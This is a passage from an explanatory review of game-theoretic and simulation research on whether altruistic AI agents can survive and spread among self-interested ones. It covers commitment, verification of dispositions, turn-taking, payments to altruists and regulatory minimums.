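### When concern for others pays

Altruism can spread if other agents recognise it and treat altruists better. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) simulates agents that inherit different altruism weights. Each pair plays an equilibrium of the game given both agents' weights, but their material payoffs determine how many offspring they have. The model assumes agents know one another's weights perfectly.

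The agents that make cooperation possible are *conditional cooperators*. They put enough weight on the other agent's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator, but not enough to cooperate with a defector. No weight meets both conditions in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, because an agent needs a weight of at least 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator but only 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. If mutual cooperation gives each agent 4.5 instead of 3, the first threshold falls to 1/9. An agent with $w = 0.2$ can then get 4.5 with agents like itself and lose nothing to defectors.

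In the simulations, where a lone defector gets 5 and the other two payoffs are 1 and 0, cooperation evolved once the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeded 4. Conditional cooperators become possible at exactly this point. Selection can therefore favour altruism when the temptation to defect is small, but this mechanism doesn't produce cooperation when the temptation is larger.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, asks whether such preferences survive when simpler strategies compete with them. Two agents choose actions $a_i$ and $a_j$, and the first receives

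$$a_i(\kappa a_j + 1 - a_i)$$

where $\kappa$ is positive if the agents' actions help each other and negative if they do harm. If all agents maximise some weighted sum of payoffs and know each other's weights, the stable weight is

$$w = \frac{\kappa}{2 - \kappa}$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$ the stable weight is 1/3, and each agent gets 0.469. Each would get 0.444 if both were self-interested and 0.5 if both had $w = 1$. At $\kappa = -0.5$ the stable weight is −0.2, which means the agents are spiteful, and both do slightly worse than if they were self-interested.

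An agent's visible weight helps it only if others respond to it. The paper therefore adds agents that take the same action whoever they face, which requires less computation. If computation reduces an agent's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to take the action that two self-interested agents would choose, so altruism disappears.

With several games, an agent with fixed actions needs a separate action for each game, while an agent with an altruism weight can use the same weight in all of them. Simulated populations settled on agents with a shared weight when the penalty for each additional action was large enough. That penalty was small compared with the payoffs but roughly 150 times the one assumed for computing a best response. A general-purpose assistant is closer to this case than a program built for one kind of task. But the result still depends on other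 agents being able to see the weights, and spite won when most of the games involved harm.

### A commitment that reduces its own support

Limits on an agent's actions may be easier to show to others than its values. In Ao and Wu's model, randomly matched owners use AI agents to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each owner chooses either a "moral" agent, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one. Owners see which kind of agent the other chose, but not what the other wants. Some owners are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who in the paper's example value mutual cooperation at 3 units more than its material payoff.

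If fewer than half of the owners are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1 when no moral agents are available. When moral agents are available, some conditional cooperators choose them, and the other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating with these agents. Ao and Wu's formulas give the following average material payoffs.

| Conditional cooperators | Owners using moral agents | Owner with a moral agent | Other conditional cooperators | Selfish owners |
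|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| 17% | 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, when a minority of owners use moral agents, everyone benefits on average, including that minority. But selfish owners gain the most, so the model predicts that selfish preferences will spread. As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer of them choose moral agents, until nobody does. All owners are then back at 1, and the population is more selfish than it was at the start.

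The share of owners who are conditional cooperators falls further when agents are easier to recognise. If owners can identify the other owner's agent only 80% of the time, moral agents attract fewer users, and the share stops falling at 21% instead of 17%. All of this depends on people's own preferences changing through material success, which could take much longer than the lifetime of an AI product.

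The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports experiments in which delegating to an agent worked as a commitment, because participants could no longer change course during the game. It also cites research in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat.

### Hundreds of language-model strategies

Hidden dispositions make it harder for altruists to last. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked for either "Collective" strategies, using words such as "altruistic", or "Selfish" ones. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, producing 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game.

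The programs played 20 rounds of three games. In the public goods game, contributions doubled and everyone shared the result. In the collective-risk game, everyone gained if at least half contributed. The third game involved a shared resource that grew back. Programs could see how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones.

The researchers first mixed each model's Collective and Selfish programs in groups of 4 to 256. Welfare generally fell as the selfish share grew. In the public goods game, it collapsed for Claude and GPT when the Collective share fell to about 40%. Gemini's programs kept welfare fairly high even when all were Selfish, because they often cooperated anyway. In the collective-risk game, groups did best when about half of the programs were Collective, since contributions beyond the threshold are wasted. With 64 Gemini players, even an all-Collective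 group achieved only half of the possible welfare from the shared resource.

In the second experiment, 512 simulated users could switch their model and instruction. Users compared payoffs in pairs and were more likely to copy the other's model and instruction if the other had earned more. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is on a scale from 0%, the worst possible total in that game, to 100%, the best.

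| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better than the 24% that would result if nobody contributed. Users weren't especially quick to copy success, with only a 73% chance of doing so even at the largest possible payoff advantage. Strengthening the tendency to copy success generally reduced the Collective share further.

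Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. A group of 4 sometimes consists entirely of Collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators, while a group of 64 almost never does. But the public goods game uses a multiplier of 2 for both sizes, so a contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of 4 and only 3% in a group of 64. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

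High welfare didn't always depend on altruistic instructions. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, the choice of model mattered more than the owner's stated attitude. Gemini ended up with 84% of users, split almost evenly between Collective and Selfish instructions.

### Verifying dispositions and helping selectively

An altruist could avoid exploitation by helping only agents that would help in return, but it must know their dispositions or past behaviour to do this. Knowing what an owner told an agent is not enough. For example, when Willis and colleagues used the word "collective" itself in the shared-resource game, all three models wrote programs closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective programs.

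Fixed programs have the advantage that others can read and test them before use. Ao and Wu cite a result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz that programs able to inspect one another can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Current standards for identifying agents provide much less information. The Agent2Agent protocol requires an "Agent Card" with details such as an agent's provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave.

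Sourbut and colleagues found it easier to estimate an agent's alignment than its capabilities from a sample of outcomes. However, their method assumes that the observer knows the agent's own payoffs for those outcomes, and a language model's payoffs are uncertain.

Ao and Wu also let owners refuse to interact after seeing each other's agents. In one resulting equilibrium, everyone, including selfish owners, uses a moral agent and refuses to deal with unconstrained ones. Each owner gets a payoff of 3, and selfish preferences no longer have an advantage. But other equilibria still favour selfish owners, so the right to refuse helps only if enough owners expect others to use it. Refusal is impossible when an altruist's contribution reaches everyone, as in the public goods game. The altruist can then punish free riders only by contributing less, which hurts the other contributors too.

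### Taking turns

If the two passengers alternate between the altruistic and the self-interested car, each averages 4, more than the 3 they get without altruists. They need to meet repeatedly, and each must be willing to take their turn in the altruistic car. If a missed turn ends the arrangement, a passenger who takes their turn gives up 1 now and gains 3 on the next trip. This is worthwhile if they value the next trip at least a third as much as this one.

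Taking turns requires more patience in larger groups. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, four owners would be better off on average with one contributor at a time, but an owner would accept its turn only if it valued each round at least about 54% as much as the one before. With 64 owners, this threshold rises to 97.5%, because an owner loses nearly one unit on its turn and recovers it in tiny amounts over the next 63 rounds.

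### Paying the altruists

Owners who gain could instead compensate those who lose. If the altruists' owners lose $L$ in total and the others gain $G$, a total payment between $L$ and $G$ can leave nobody worse off if it is divided suitably. Such a payment exists exactly when total welfare has not fallen. The table applies this to several examples, each comparing a group with one altruist to the same group with none.

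| Example | Altruist's loss | Others' total gain | Payment from each other owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Shared server, $w = 0.5$ | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.031 to 0.049 |
| Public goods, 4 agents | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Public goods, 64 agents | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.015 to 0.031 |
| Repairing damage for an agent without a backup | 4 | 2 | none possible |

Payments can also change which agents owners choose. Suppose the passenger in a self-interested car pays 2 to the passenger in an altruistic one, leaving each with 4. Neither would gain by switching, since each would get 3 if both cars were self-interested and 3.2 if both were altruistic. Any payment between 1 and 2.8 makes it an equilibrium for exactly one passenger to choose the altruistic car.

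The passengers have to agree on the payment in advance, because the one who gains would rather not pay after the trip. In a large group, paying is also a social dilemma, because each of the 63 other owners would save at least 0.015 by refusing, and the altruist would contribute anyway. A platform could solve this by collecting the payment as a fee, if the fee doesn't cost too much to administer. On the shared server, the scheme fails if less than about 64% of the gainer's payment reaches the altruist's owner.

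If the payer can see what an agent does, they can pay for the action directly. A self-interested car that receives 1.5 for taking the beach road will take it when the other car is on the motorway. Paying an agent to be altruistic is therefore most useful where a contract can't cover the behaviour that matters, such as hidden effort. But the payer then needs some other way to check that the agent is altruistic.

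### Requiring a minimum from everyone

A regulator or platform could remove the owners' dilemma by setting a minimum altruism weight for every agent. In the car example, the minimum must be above 1/3 to have any effect, because a car with a lower weight still takes the motorway. A minimum of $w = 1$ raises each passenger's payoff from 3 to 3.2, or to an average of 4 if the cars can also take turns. This rule is fairer than relying on one altruist, but if the cars can't take turns, the total payoff is 6.4, less than the 8 that a single altruist achieves.

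It also requires a way to check every agent, and authority over every owner. Owners who dislike the rule may not use the technology. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, the median answer was 59 out of 100 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. They warn that such a rule could cause more deaths by delaying safer cars than it would prevent. The risk is smaller when the required sacrifice is modest or when owners have no good alternative to the regulated agent.
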